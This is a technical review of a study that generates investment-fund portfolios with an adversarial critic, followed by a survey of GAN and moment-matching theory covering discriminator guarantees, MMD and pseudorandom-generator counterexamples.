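Zero-trade is a strong baseline in other data too. *Institutional Equity Holdings Prediction Using Node Affinities of Dynamic Graphs* (Izadifar and Rahmati, 2026) tests models that predict the next quarter's portfolio weights for 99 large US investment managers. The score measures how well a prediction ranks a manager's holdings, with 1 as a perfect ranking. Repeating last quarter's portfolio scored 0.8891. The best trained model scored 0.9127, and all the others did worse than repetition. A generator that produces realistic-looking portfolios may owe much of its success to the previous portfolio in its input.

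### How strong is the evidence of over-diversification?

The count error is sensitive to tiny holdings. Suppose a real fund has 1% of its money in each of 100 stocks. A generator copies this portfolio but also puts 0.02% in each of 84 other stocks, scaling the original positions down slightly. The count error is 84, although the extra stocks hold less than 2% of the money. The Herfindahl index falls only from 0.0100 to 0.0097. A generator whose last layer can't output exact zeros could easily produce such tiny holdings.

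The generator's concentration error is 0.0089, so tiny holdings can't fully explain its errors. But this is close to the concentration error of both random trade (0.0095) and zero-trade (0.0072). The critic cut the count error by 82% and the concentration error by 47%. The study didn't measure how much money the generator alone put into stocks that the real fund didn't hold, which would be useful to know.

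Scholl and colleagues report the three errors only as averages over all funds, so readers can't tell whether the generator alone went wrong everywhere or mostly for the concentrated funds. This matters because holding hundreds of stocks is correct for an index fund and wrong for most others. Active funds also vary a lot. *Bold Portfolios* (Caquineau, Gorbatikov and Paganelli, 2026), an analysis of more than 5,800 European-domiciled funds for the research firm Morningstar, includes examples with fewer than 30 stocks, 200 stocks and around 8,000. It combines six measures of concentration, including the number of holdings and the Herfindahl index, because any single one can mislead. The 200-stock fund, for example, looks diversified but has 41% of its money in financial companies.

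### What happened when the strategies moved to another market

The second piece of evidence is a transfer test, in which Scholl and colleagues extracted the strategy code from a portfolio in one market and had the allocator apply it in another. If the code captures the manager's approach, the new portfolio should have similar exposures even though it holds different stocks.

| Change in exposure after the transfer | With critic | Generator alone |
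|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.202 | 0.438 |
| Company size | 0.006 | 0.609 |
| Value (book value to market price) | 0.055 | 0.052 |
| Momentum | 0.098 | 0.129 |

The text gives one worked example. With the critic, the size exposure went from −0.773 to −0.767 and the market exposure from −1.037 to −0.835. With the generator alone, size went from −0.773 to −0.164 and momentum from 0.171 to 0.042. These differences match the table exactly, so the table probably describes this one swap, not an average over many. If so, the large advantage on company size could be specific to one fund.

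According to the paper, the generator alone also produced a portfolio with 189 holdings, nearly double the original number, and a Herfindahl index of 0.0089, which corresponds to about 112 effective holdings. Scholl and colleagues take this as confirmation that, without a critic, the generator reaches its target exposures by over-diversifying.

But in this test the generator didn't reach the target exposures. It lost most of the fund's tilt towards large companies and most of its momentum exposure. Both moved towards zero, which is probably the market average here. A fund that only buys stocks can't have a market sensitivity of −1, so the figures must be relative to something. A portfolio spread over the whole market would also have exposures near the average. So the generator may have produced the 189 holdings by falling back on something close to the average portfolio when given an unfamiliar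 market, rather than by finding an unrealistic way to match the target. That would also be a failure, but a different one from the degenerate solutions of the previous section, which satisfy the training statistics exactly.

### Did the generator alone match its exposures at all?

The claim about over-diversification depends on the generator alone having the right exposures, at least on the ordinary test, but no table shows whether it had them. The closest reported result is on style drift, which measures how much a fund's exposures, relative to the market average, change from one month to the next. Average drift is 0.13 for real funds, about twice that for factor-tilt, and 1.34 for random trading. Scholl and colleagues write that drift was consistent between the generator alone and the full model, and infer that the exposure loss is enough for a stable style because the generator alone achieves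 the desired mean exposures. But they don't report either model's drift, and a portfolio's exposures can be stable at the wrong values.

Another column of the results is evidence for the opposite conclusion. The total loss $L_G$ was 2.820 for the generator alone and 1.088 for the full model, a gap of 1.73. The two critic losses differ by only 0.140 and 0.027 between the models, so they explain little of this gap unless their weights are large. If the same formula applies to both rows, the generator alone could have matched exposures as well as the full model only if the weight on the replication loss was about 12 or more. With a smaller weight, the rest of the gap must come from the generator's worse match to the exposures. This evidence is indirect, and one more column of results would settle the question.

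### Where the critic did not help

Turnover is the clearest case. Zero-trade never trades, so its turnover error of 0.1716 equals the real funds' average monthly turnover. That is about 206% a year, within the 100% to 250% range that Scholl and colleagues report. The full model's error is 0.5451, more than three times Zero-trade's.

An error this large must come from too much trading. A model can't trade less than zero, so if it trades too little, its error can be at most the fund's real turnover. The full model therefore trades at least twice as much as real funds do on average, and about four times as much if it overshoots every time. The generator alone had a larger error, 0.9232, so the critic did help somewhat. But the critic receives both months' weights as input and could in principle have learned to penalise excessive trading until it disappeared. Giving a critic the relevant information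 evidently doesn't guarantee that it will learn to use it well. Scholl and colleagues also note that the critic could still separate real portfolios from generated ones at the end of training.

The second case is closeness to the efficient frontier. In portfolio theory, the frontier is the set of portfolios with the highest possible return at each level of risk. Scholl and colleagues calculated it from actual returns, measured each portfolio's distance from it, and ranked that distance against those of random portfolios of the same style. A higher score means the portfolio was closer to the frontier.

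| Fund category | Real funds | Generator alone | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | 95.5% | 61.6% | 91.1% |
| Growth | 90.4% | 49.8% | 48.7% |
| Core | 82.7% | 37.7% | 58.2% |
| Value | 67.0% | 37.4% | 52.5% |

The critic helped a lot for index funds and noticeably for core and value funds. It made no difference for growth funds, where both models were more than 40 points below the real funds. Growth funds may be especially hard to imitate if their managers make a few large bets. In the Morningstar data, Caquineau and colleagues found that growth funds tend to hold fewer stocks and are the most concentrated group in Europe, the US and global equities. Scholl and colleagues don't report count errors by category, so this explanation is a guess.

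The paper mentions that adding the Sharpe ratio (return per unit of risk) to the objective improves the frontier scores, but it gives no numbers and leaves this for other work. Still, an explicit target helped with something the critic had failed to fix.

In the transfer test, the value exposure changed by 0.055 with the critic and 0.052 without it. The generator alone scored 0.263 on the synthetic loss, compared with 0.236 for the full model, although only the full model had trained to reduce that loss. If the generator alone produced absurd portfolios, one might expect a critic to separate them from real ones more easily than this.

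A simple linear classifier can predict a fund's official style category from its strategy code with an average recall of 77%, meaning that it finds 77% of the funds in a typical category. This is a good sign for the encoder, but Scholl and colleagues don't report the same test without the critic, so the result doesn't show whether the critic makes a difference. The recall is also less surprising than it sounds, because the official categories depend on average factor exposures and four of the eight numbers in the code come from exposures.

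### The critic also had more information

Even if we accept the count errors as reported, they don't show that adversarial training caused the difference. The exposure loss depends only on the four exposures, while the critic also gets all 500 weights. Training without the critic therefore removes both a learned comparison and the information about individual weights.

A proper experiment would vary them separately:

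| | Fixed comparison | Learned comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures only | Generator alone | Not tested |
| Full weights | Not tested | Generator with critic |

The study tested only two of the four combinations, in opposite corners of the table. If a fixed comparison of the full weights also brought the count error down to around 15, we would conclude that the loss needs to depend on the weights. If the error stayed near 84, that would be good evidence that the critic itself helps. The other untested case, a critic that gets only exposures (top right), is less interesting. It would probably allow plenty of over-diversification, because it can't distinguish two portfolios with the same exposures.

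A kernel distance is one candidate for the bottom left corner. The designer picks a fixed formula for how similar two portfolios are, such as one that decreases with the squared distance between their weights. The loss then compares the average similarity among generated portfolios, among real ones, and between the two groups. The comparison requires no learning, but with a suitable formula the distance is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

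An even simpler control is to keep the exposure loss and add a term for concentration, $(\|\hat{w}\|_2^2 - \|w\|_2^2)^2$, where $\|w\|_2^2$ is the Herfindahl index. This would exclude the spread-out portfolios, but it doesn't guarantee a realistic number of holdings. A portfolio with 15.35% in one stock and 0.17% in each of the other 499 has an index of 0.025, the same as a portfolio of 40 equal holdings. So the count error would be a fair test of this control, as long as it wasn't part of the training loss.

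The experiments on image generators come closer to separating the two factors, because they compare a frozen feature network with a trainable one.

### Was the concentration target already there?

Scholl and colleagues may already have run the control with a concentration target, because their paper is inconsistent about the ablation. In the baselines section, they list exposure, concentration and turnover losses for the generator alone. In the evaluation section, they describe concentration and turnover as metrics they deliberately excluded from training. The formula for the full model contains only the exposure loss.

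If the generator alone did train on all three losses, its concentration and turnover errors aren't held out. The result would also look worse for moment matching, since a concentration target would have failed to prevent over-diversification. But this is hard to believe given the size of the errors. The generator's turnover error was 0.9232, when copying one of its own inputs would have given 0.1716, and its concentration error was also higher than that of copying. Either the concentration and turnover losses had very little weight, or the training went badly, or those losses weren't used. In the first two cases, the ablation shows that this generator missed its targets, but not that hitting them would produce unrealistic portfolios.

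The generator seems more likely to have trained on exposures alone. In that case, the evaluation is sound, but the comparison has the problem described above, because only the critic had any information about concentration.

It is also unclear whether the number 0.0089 is correct in both places it appears, as the generator's average concentration error on the test set and as the Herfindahl index of the 189-stock portfolio in the transfer test. Both could be correct. If the original fund had an index of 0.0178 (about 56 effective holdings), which is reasonable for a fund with around 100 stocks, then the generated index and the error would both be 0.0089. But it would be quite a coincidence for the value from one transferred portfolio to match an average over the whole test set to four decimal places.

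The other figure for the same portfolio suggests a possible explanation. Subtracting the average count error of 84 from 189 leaves 105, and 189 is indeed nearly double 105. Scholl and colleagues say they are combining the transfer results with the earlier table when they introduce these figures. Perhaps the 189 holdings are an average from the ordinary test, and 0.0089 is an error that they mislabelled as an index. In that case the transfer test adds no independent evidence of over-diversification. The preprint has only one version, from 30 October 2025, so no revision clears this up.

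### What the factor-tilt baseline adds

Factor-tilt also matches exposures to within 10% without a critic, but its count error is only 31 and its concentration error is lower than zero-trade's. So matching exposures doesn't have to lead to over-diversification. The obvious difference is that factor-tilt starts from a portfolio that a real manager held, while a neural network starts from random parameters. This fits the simple models in the previous section, where the portfolio that training reached depended on its starting point.

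The comparison is imperfect, however. Factor-tilt has a turnover error of 1.2776, on a scale where replacing every stock gives a turnover of 2. By the same reasoning as before, its average turnover must be at least 1.1, so it replaces more than half of the portfolio, and little of the real manager's portfolio is left by the end. Its random changes may still roughly preserve the number of holdings if they mostly affect stocks the fund already owns, but the paper doesn't describe them in enough detail to tell.

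The generator alone also receives last month's weights, so it too could have started from a real portfolio, but the exposure loss doesn't reward this. To test how much the starting point matters, one could build the allocator to output changes to last month's weights instead of a whole new portfolio, and train it with and without the critic.

### The missing comparison in a neighbouring field

*Non-adversarial training of Neural SDEs with signature kernel scores* (Issa, Horvath and colleagues, 2023) directly compares a critic with a fixed kernel for generating price paths. Its generators are neural stochastic differential equations, in which neural networks determine how a price drifts and how strongly random shocks move it. One version trained against a Wasserstein critic, and the other trained on a fixed kernel that compares whole paths through their signatures, which are infinite lists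 of integrals that describe a path's shape.

Issa and colleagues evaluated the generators by using a standard statistical test to compare generated and real exchange rates at five points along the path. They repeated the test 5,000 times at the 5% level, so a perfect generator should fail about 5% of the time.

| Failure rate, first to last time point | Euro/dollar | Dollar/yen |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | 63% to 100% | 21% to 70% |
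| Full signature kernel | 13% to 4% | 9% to 3% |
| Signatures cut off at level 5 | 4% to 38% | 44% to 98% |

The full kernel did much better than the critic. It was also the only method that appeared to reproduce the negative correlation between the two currency pairs. The method in the last row also makes a fixed comparison, but uses only the first five levels of the signature. It beat the critic on one currency pair and lost on the other, so whether a fixed statistic does better than a critic depends on which statistic is used.

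Zhang, Viktorov and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Training of Neural Stochastic Differential Equations by Matching Finite Dimensional Distributions*, got a similar result with a simpler fixed score, which compares the joint distribution of prices at two randomly chosen times. They prove that these two-time distributions determine the whole distribution under certain assumptions, including that the future of the process depends only on its current state. On silver prices, their generator failed the test 6% to 10% of the time, while the one trained with a critic failed 70% to 100% of the time.

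Both papers propose the fixed score that wins, so the researchers had a reason to tune it carefully. Critics for this kind of generator are also known to be hard to train, and small changes in the settings can make them fail. Price paths also differ from portfolios, since a path has no equivalent of holding too many stocks. Even so, these results make it harder to assume that a fixed comparison of the full weights would have failed in the fund study.

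### One run of each model

Scholl and colleagues report no repeated training runs and no error bars. Each row of their results gives a single number for each metric, so readers can't tell how much it would change if the researchers retrained the model from different random parameters.

Work on image generators gives some idea of how much results can vary between training runs. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained 25 copies of the same image generator that differed only in their random seeds. They measured the Fréchet distance between generated and real images, using ten different sets of samples from each copy. The average distance was 34.7, with a standard deviation of 0.44 between copies and 0.14 between sets of samples from the same copy. Drawing more samples from one trained model therefore doesn't capture most of the variation. Those generators didn't use a critic,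 but *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017) describes a similar experiment that retrained each adversarial model 50 times. The final distance varied only slightly, but the paper still recommends comparing the whole distribution of results instead of the best run.

If the fund models vary by only a few percent, as the image generators did, the difference between count errors of 84 and 15 is far too large to be chance. But nobody has measured how much the fund models vary. They have much less data, and a count of small holdings may be less stable than an average over 50,000 images. The gap between 15 for the full model and 23 for zero-trade is less certain. The frontier scores for growth funds, 49.8% and 48.7%, are effectively the same. The style classification test had 138 large-cap growth funds, and if the frontier scores are shares of a similarly sized group, sampling error alone would be about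 four percentage points.

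## How is a discriminator supposed to rule out such solutions, and what does theory guarantee?

In the made-up market of 500 stocks, suppose every real fund has an exposure of 0.5 and holds 40 stocks at 2.5% each. The generator, trained only on the exposure loss, always produces the tilted portfolio, which holds all 500 stocks. We now add a critic that receives all the portfolio weights. If the critic learns to sum the squared weights, its score is the Herfindahl index, which is 0.025 for every real fund and 0.0025 for the generated portfolio.

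The ideal Wasserstein critic in this market does nearly the same thing. Since the generator has only one output $g$, an optimal score for a portfolio $w$ is its distance from $g$. Writing $H(w)$ for the Herfindahl index, any portfolio with the right exposure satisfies

$$\|w - g\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + \|g\|^2 - 2\,w \cdot g = H(w) + 0.0025 - 0.005 = H(w) - 0.0025$$

The product $w \cdot g$ is 0.0025 for all of these portfolios, because each weight in $g$ is $(1 + 0.5\,x_i)/500$, so the product depends only on the exposure of $w$. The critic's score is √0.0225 = 0.15 for every real fund and 0 for the generated portfolio. This score depends only on concentration, even though the loss has no explicit concentration term.

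Next, the generator changes its weights to raise its score. Suppose the critic has learned the plain sum of squares. Moving a little money from a stock with weight $a$ to one with weight $b$ then changes the score at a rate of $2(b - a)$. The generator can therefore raise its score by moving money from small holdings to large ones, while the exposure loss keeps the exposure near 0.5.

At the start, the gradient is zero in every direction that preserves the exposure, because the tilted portfolio is the least concentrated one with this exposure. But a small deviation $d$ in such a direction raises the index by $\|d\|^2$ and produces a gradient proportional to $d$, so small differences between stocks, for example from the random seed, grow.

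With a fixed critic, the generator would overshoot and end up with a portfolio of only two stocks. But the critic keeps training, and once the generated portfolios are more concentrated than the real ones, its updates lower the scores of very concentrated portfolios. The highest-scoring index then moves towards 0.025.

The generator might then produce the lopsided portfolio from the previous section, with 15.35% in one stock and 0.17% in each of the others. Its index is also 0.025, but the sum of cubed weights is 0.0036, compared with 0.0006 for a real fund. A critic that learns this difference pushes the generator away from the lopsided portfolio as well. In moment matching, someone would have to notice each of these problems and add a statistic by hand.

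### What the critic needs

A critic that receives only exposures can't detect over-diversification, however large it is or however long it trains. A critic that receives the portfolio weights can also fail if it is linear. It computes $a \cdot w$ for some fixed vector $a$, so its average score depends only on the average portfolio. If real managers choose their 40 stocks more or less at random, subject to the exposure of 0.5, their average portfolio is close to the tilted whole-market portfolio. The linear critic then gives almost the same average score to the real funds and to a generator that always holds that portfolio.

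One hidden layer is enough to fix this. Consider

$$h(w) = \sum_i \max(0,\; w_i - 0.005)$$

which adds up how far each holding exceeds 0.5%. It is 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 for a real fund and 0 for the tilted portfolio, whose largest weight is 0.37%. If training ends with a gap below 0.1 for every function the critic can represent, and $h$ is one of them, then the generated portfolios must average at least 0.7 on $h$.

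This still allows nearly 30% of the generated portfolios to be tilted if the rest are more concentrated than real funds. A second layer can map $h$ to approximately 1 when it is above 0.4 and approximately 0 when it is lower. The same gap of 0.1 then limits the tilted portfolios to about 10%.

The guarantee also depends on the critic finding the largest gap. A small gap in a training log may mean the distributions are close, or that the critic is poor.

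### Critics that search for mismatched moments

It is usually hard to tell what a critic network has learned. Some designs restrict the critic so that the statistic it finds can be described simply.

In *On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes*, Zhang (2022) analyses a critic that projects the data onto a direction $\beta$ of length at most 1 and squares the result. If the data have zero mean, the average of $(\beta \cdot x)^2$ is the variance along that direction. Zhang proves that the best $\beta$ is the direction in which the real and generated covariance matrices differ most, which is the eigenvector of their difference with the largest absolute eigenvalue.

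For example, suppose the real data have two coordinates with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, while the generator produces two independent coordinates with variance 1. Both individual variances match, but the critic finds the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, in which the real variance is 1.8 and the generated variance is 1. The other diagonal works equally well, with variances of 0.2 and 1. The critic detects the missing correlation even though nobody listed it as a target.

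McGAN, a 2017 method, matches the means and covariances of neural network features between real and generated data, while the network is trained to increase the mismatch. According to Li and colleagues, matching the second moments exactly requires matrix decompositions, which makes the method hard to extend to higher moments.

Their own method, MMD GAN, avoids the decompositions by using a kernel. It measures the similarity of two examples by passing both through a feature network $f_\phi$ and computing

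$$k_\phi(x, y) = \exp\left(-\|f_\phi(x) - f_\phi(y)\|^2\right)$$

The squared maximum mean discrepancy is the average similarity between two real examples, plus that between two generated ones, minus twice that between a real and a generated example. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Update $\phi$ several times to increase the discrepancy.
2. Update the generator once to reduce it.

The simplest feature network multiplies its input by a number $\phi$. Two random 40-stock funds with an exposure of 0.5 share about four stocks, which makes their squared distance about 0.045. Each is at a squared distance of 0.0225 from the tilted portfolio. The squared discrepancy is then

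$$\left(1 - e^{-0.0225\,\phi^2}\right)^2$$

At $\phi = 1$ this is only 0.0005, because all of these portfolios are nearly identical under the kernel. At $\phi = 10$ it is 0.80. A fixed kernel at the wrong scale has the same problem, but MMD GAN can adjust the scale during training. A deeper feature network can also change which differences between portfolios count.

But if the adjustable $f_\phi$ gives two different examples the same features, the kernel can't distinguish them. Li and colleagues' theory therefore requires $f_\phi$ to be injective, meaning that different inputs always give different features. Under this and some milder conditions, they prove that the largest discrepancy goes to zero exactly when the generated distribution converges to the real one. To encourage injectivity, they train a decoder to reconstruct each example from its features, but their experiments suggest that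 training also works without the decoder.

When the critic learns which statistics to compare, training may also fail to converge. In Zhang's model, the generator can always remove the mismatch in the critic's current direction, but with a finite number of samples it can't make the two covariance matrices exactly equal, so another direction always has a mismatch. Zhang proves that this game almost surely has no Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither network can improve by changing alone. The result applies to a specific kind of Gaussian process, and a critic that respects the symmetry of that process can restore a unique equilibrium.

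### The result for an ideal discriminator

Goodfellow and colleagues proved the best-known guarantee in their original paper. It applies to a discriminator that can be any function at all. Substituting the best one, $D = p/(p+q)$, into the objective gives

$$E_p\left[\log \frac{p}{p+q}\right] + E_q\left[\log \frac{q}{p+q}\right] = -\log 4 + 2\,\text{JS}(p, q)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is defined through the mixture $m = (p+q)/2$:

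$$\text{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}E_p\left[\log \frac{p}{m}\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}E_q\left[\log \frac{q}{m}\right]$$

Both terms are Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences, which are never negative and are zero only when the two distributions are the same. The objective therefore reaches its minimum, −log 4, only when $q = p$. This rules out every degenerate solution, including over-diversification and mode collapse.

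Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) point out in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that this requires both an extremely flexible discriminator and a very large number of examples. With finite data, an unrestricted discriminator can memorise the training examples and reject everything else, even the output of a perfect generator.

They illustrate this with a Gaussian in many dimensions, scaled so that a typical point is at distance 1 from the centre. Two independent points are then about 1.4 apart. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the Gaussian and a finite sample from it is log 2, its maximum, and the Wasserstein distance is at least 1.1. This holds even if the sample size grows as any fixed power of the dimension. So we can't distinguish a perfect generator from a bad one by computing either distance on the training data.

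### What a restricted discriminator enforces

Real discriminators have a limited size, which makes their scores on the training data more reliable but weakens the guarantee. Liu and colleagues work out what guarantee remains in the simple case where the discriminator can learn only a weighted sum of fixed features $\psi(x)$. For a large family of losses based on different divergences, the generator minimises the loss exactly when $E_q[\psi] = E_p[\psi]$. The game therefore has the same solutions as plain moment matching.

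They also show that a GAN with a neural network discriminator amounts to taking the worst case over many of these linear games, one for each setting of the hidden layers. The GAN therefore matches many more moments, but only those the network can express.

This analysis assumes that the generator can reach the target moments. Liu and Chaudhuri (2018), in *The Inductive Bias of Restricted f-GANs*, study generators that can't. For a linear discriminator whose coefficient vector has length at most $R$, and a loss based on the KL divergence, the generator minimises

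$$\min_{p'} \; R\,\|E_p[\psi] - E_{p'}[\psi]\| + \text{KL}(p' \,\|\, q)$$

The intermediate distribution $p'$ can be any distribution. The first term measures how far its moments are from the real ones, and the second measures how far the generator's distribution $q$ is from $p'$. Liu and Chaudhuri describe this objective as a combination of moment matching and maximum likelihood, the standard method of making the observed data as probable as possible. It still allows degenerate solutions, because if $q$ has the right moments, setting $p' = q$ makes both terms zero.

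*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) shows that a gap of exactly zero for every available discriminator implies $q = p$ if weighted sums of those discriminators can approximate every bounded continuous function. This is because a weighted sum has no gap if none of its parts has one. The paper also proves that results on the training data carry over to the full distribution if the set of discriminators is small enough, however large the generator is. It argues that several practical GANs satisfy both conditions.

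However, training never makes the gap exactly zero. If each discriminator has a gap of at most $\varepsilon$, a weighted sum of them with coefficients $a_1, a_2, \dots$ can have a gap of up to $\varepsilon \sum_j |a_j|$. Approximating a complicated function may take very large coefficients, in which case a small $\varepsilon$ does not guarantee a small gap for that function.

### Why a generator with few outputs can pass

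Arora and colleagues prove how large the remaining difference can be. Take a discriminator with $n$ parameters and scores between 0 and 1, and let $L$ bound how fast its scores change as the parameters change. Draw $m$ examples from the real distribution and build a generator that only ever outputs those $m$ examples. If

$$m \ge \frac{c\, n \log(L n / \varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for a certain constant $c$, then with probability at least $1 - e^{-n}$, no setting of the discriminator's parameters gives a gap larger than $\varepsilon$ between this generator and the real distribution.

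For a single discriminator, the average score over $m$ random examples is close to the average over the whole distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, limits the probability that the two differ by more than $\varepsilon/2$ to $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$.

There are infinitely many parameter settings, but nearby ones give nearly the same scores. About $(8L/\varepsilon)^n$ settings, spread out as a grid, are enough for every other setting to be close to one of them. Adding up the failure probabilities gives

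$$\left(\frac{8L}{\varepsilon}\right)^n \cdot 2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$$

which is tiny once $m$ is well above $2n\log(8L/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$. In that case all the discriminators on the grid have small errors at the same time, and so do the ones in between. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to $n$ and doesn't depend directly on how varied the real distribution is.

More training data doesn't help, because the bound comes from the discriminator's size and holds even with unlimited examples from the real distribution. But the bound is large. For a million parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $n/\varepsilon^2$ is 100 million before including the constant and the logarithm, so the theorem doesn't show that a generator with only a thousand outputs would pass. Measurements of trained GANs do find limited variety, though.

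Every output in this counterexample is a real example, so none is unrealistic. The generator would seriously lack variety, but this isn't over-diversification. Arora and colleagues also argue that if human vision works like a network of moderate size, a generator whose images such networks can't distinguish from real ones could look realistic to people without having learned the distribution.

By the same theorem, with enough examples, the largest gap on the training data is close to the largest gap on the full distributions. In the portfolio case, if a small critic can represent $h$ and training brings the largest gap close to zero, new generated portfolios will also be about as concentrated as real ones, on average.

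A second result makes it harder to interpret a discriminator that can only guess. Arora and colleagues show that a mixture of roughly $n \log(n/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ simple generators can reduce every discriminator with $n$ parameters to guessing, whatever the real distribution is. They also show how to combine the mixture into one larger network. They prove that such a generator exists, but not that gradient descent would find it.

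### Would a much larger discriminator be enough?

A discriminator far larger than the generator may still fail to distinguish the generated distribution from the target, even though a small generator can produce only certain distributions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) give strong evidence for this in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, using an idea from cryptography.

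A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string of bits, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. In a local pseudorandom generator, each output bit depends on only a constant number $k$ of seed bits. Oded Goldreich's candidate picks $k$ random positions in the seed for each output bit and applies a fixed rule to the bits there. A very small neural network can compute each output bit.

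Suppose such a generator turns a 100-bit seed into a 1,000-bit string. It can produce at most $2^{100}$ of the $2^{1000}$ possible strings. About $2^{469}$ strings lie within 100 bit flips of any given string, so at most about $2^{569}$ strings are that close to at least one output. Almost every truly random string therefore differs from every output in more than 100 places, which makes the Wasserstein distance large. But if the cryptographic assumption holds, no discriminator of polynomial size (one whose size grows as a fixed power of the seed length) can detect more than a negligible difference between the generator's outputs and truly random strings.

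Chen and colleagues extend this from bits to continuous data. The seed can be Gaussian, and the target can be any sufficiently varied distribution that a constant-depth network produces. For each such target, there is a constant-depth generator whose output is far from the target in Wasserstein distance but passes every polynomial-size discriminator. In their experiments, a discriminator trained by standard methods could not distinguish the output of Goldreich's construction from random bits.

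The theorem proves only that these generators exist, and nobody has shown that GAN training tends to find them. They also don't undermine the portfolio argument, because a small network can compute a Herfindahl index, and any statistic that is easy to compute has to match. Any remaining errors would be ones that no efficient test would reveal, and they may not matter for many uses.

The assumption behind the theorem is that some local generator with constant $k$ is secure against all tests of polynomial size. Nobody has proved it, and Chen and colleagues show that even a much weaker unconditional result would settle major open questions about the power of circuits. Several results from 2026 bear on it:

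- Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that this logic problem needs exponential time. OpenAI refuted it too, with an algorithm that also covers clauses of $k$ variables. Asking whether some seed produces a given string is a problem of this type, so breaking a local generator can't require fully exponential time. But the assumption needs only security against polynomial time, which a subexponential algorithm doesn't contradict. As Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates, OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.
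- D’Antona, Méaux and Ünal (2026), in *On the Common Bias of Majorities*, present polynomial-time attacks on some generators of Goldreich's type. These attacks apply when the number of seed bits behind each output bit grows in proportion to the seed length, whereas Chen and colleagues assume a constant number.
- Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks on Goldreich’s Pseudorandom Generators by Grouping and Solving*, show that particular instances are weaker than their designers claimed. One configuration of FiLIP, a related cipher, has a 397-bit key and a claimed security level of 80 bits, but falls to about $2^{59}$ rounds of equation solving. This is a warning about specific parameters and doesn't give a polynomial-time attack on every candidate.

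None of these results refutes the assumption, so the theorem's conclusion remains conditional on it.

### When matching a few statistics is enough

All of these counterexamples depend on what the generator can produce. A discriminator can give much stronger guarantees for a more limited family of generators. For example, if the generator can only produce two equally likely numbers, it can't produce a bell curve, and 2 and 8 are the only solution with a mean of 5 and a mean square of 34.

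Bai, Ma and Risteski (2019) design discriminators for specific families of generators, including invertible neural networks. If a network is invertible, we can run it backwards to recover the seed of any output and calculate the output's probability density. A discriminator with a similar structure can then compute $\log p(x) - \log q(x)$, provided that the real data also come from a network in the family. The gap for this function is

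$$E_p\left[\log \frac{p}{q}\right] - E_q\left[\log \frac{p}{q}\right] = \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) + \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

Both terms are nonnegative, so a small gap forces both to be small. Invertibility rules out a generator that repeats a finite set of examples, because an invertible network can't produce such a distribution. The guarantee requires a strong assumption about the data. Chen and colleagues note that guarantees of this kind either need conditions such as invertibility or become weak in high dimensions.

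Li and Dou (2020), in *Making Method of Moments Great Again?*, study two-layer generators with polynomial activations, which need not be invertible, and assume that a network of the same type produced the real data. If the discriminator can be any polynomial up to a certain degree, the game is equivalent to matching all moments up to that degree. They prove that matching moments up to a constant order is enough to make the Wasserstein distance between the generated and real distributions small, with a number of examples that grows only polynomially.

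The proof recovers the true network from its moments. Each output coordinate is a weighted sum of hidden units, and the moments of that coordinate determine the weights. The joint moments of pairs of coordinates then determine the direction of the weight vector that each hidden unit applies to the seed. The proof requires some technical conditions, such as slightly random weights in the true network, to exclude cases where different networks have the same moments.

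Li and Dou also studied early GAN training on images of handwritten digits. They found that the generator first learned to match low-degree moments, but in another run with the same settings and a different random seed, it got stuck and failed to match them.

If portfolio critics behave similarly, this is fairly good news for detecting over-diversification, because the Herfindahl index is a second-degree polynomial in the weights and a critic might learn differences in it early. This behavior also suggests that adversarial training may begin as a form of moment matching.

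These results mostly describe what a generator has learned if training succeeds. In *Forward Super-Resolution*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2021) prove that a form of adversarial training reaches a good solution for certain image-like distributions. They assume that an unknown network generates each image, with each layer determining a sharper version than the last, and that only a few features are active in any small patch. The generator being trained has the same structure. Gradient training then recovers the distribution to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time.

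The training procedure is more elaborate than an ordinary GAN's. It initializes the output layers from the covariance of image patches and uses different discriminators to learn different parts of the generator. Allen-Zhu and Li present experiments suggesting that real images and trained GANs roughly fit their assumptions, but they leave open how to prove the result with one discriminator throughout.

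## How far does moment matching get with richer fixed statistics?

The exposure loss fails because it compares only four numbers per portfolio. One way to compare more is to train a critic. Another is to use a much richer set of fixed statistics, ideally one that no degenerate solution can match.

### A fixed distance that is zero only for a perfect match

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which MMD GAN uses with a learned kernel, also works with a fixed one. In symbols, its square for a kernel $k(x, y)$ is

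$$\text{MMD}^2(p, q) = E[k(x, x')] + E[k(y, y')] - 2\,E[k(x, y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent real examples, and $y$ and $y'$ are independent generated ones.

To see which moments this compares, take the Gaussian kernel for single numbers, $k(x, y) = e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$. Expanding it as a power series gives

$$\text{MMD}^2(p, q) = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n!} \left( E_p\left[x^n e^{-x^2/2}\right] - E_q\left[x^n e^{-x^2/2}\right] \right)^2$$

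This is the moment-matching loss again, except that the list of functions is infinite and each one has a weight.

With the longer list of statistics, the bell curve from the earlier example no longer matches the real data of 2 and 8. It has the same mean and mean square, but its squared MMD is 0.50 + 0.23 − 0.40 = 0.33, because its outputs are less similar to each other than the real data are, and many are far from both 2 and 8.

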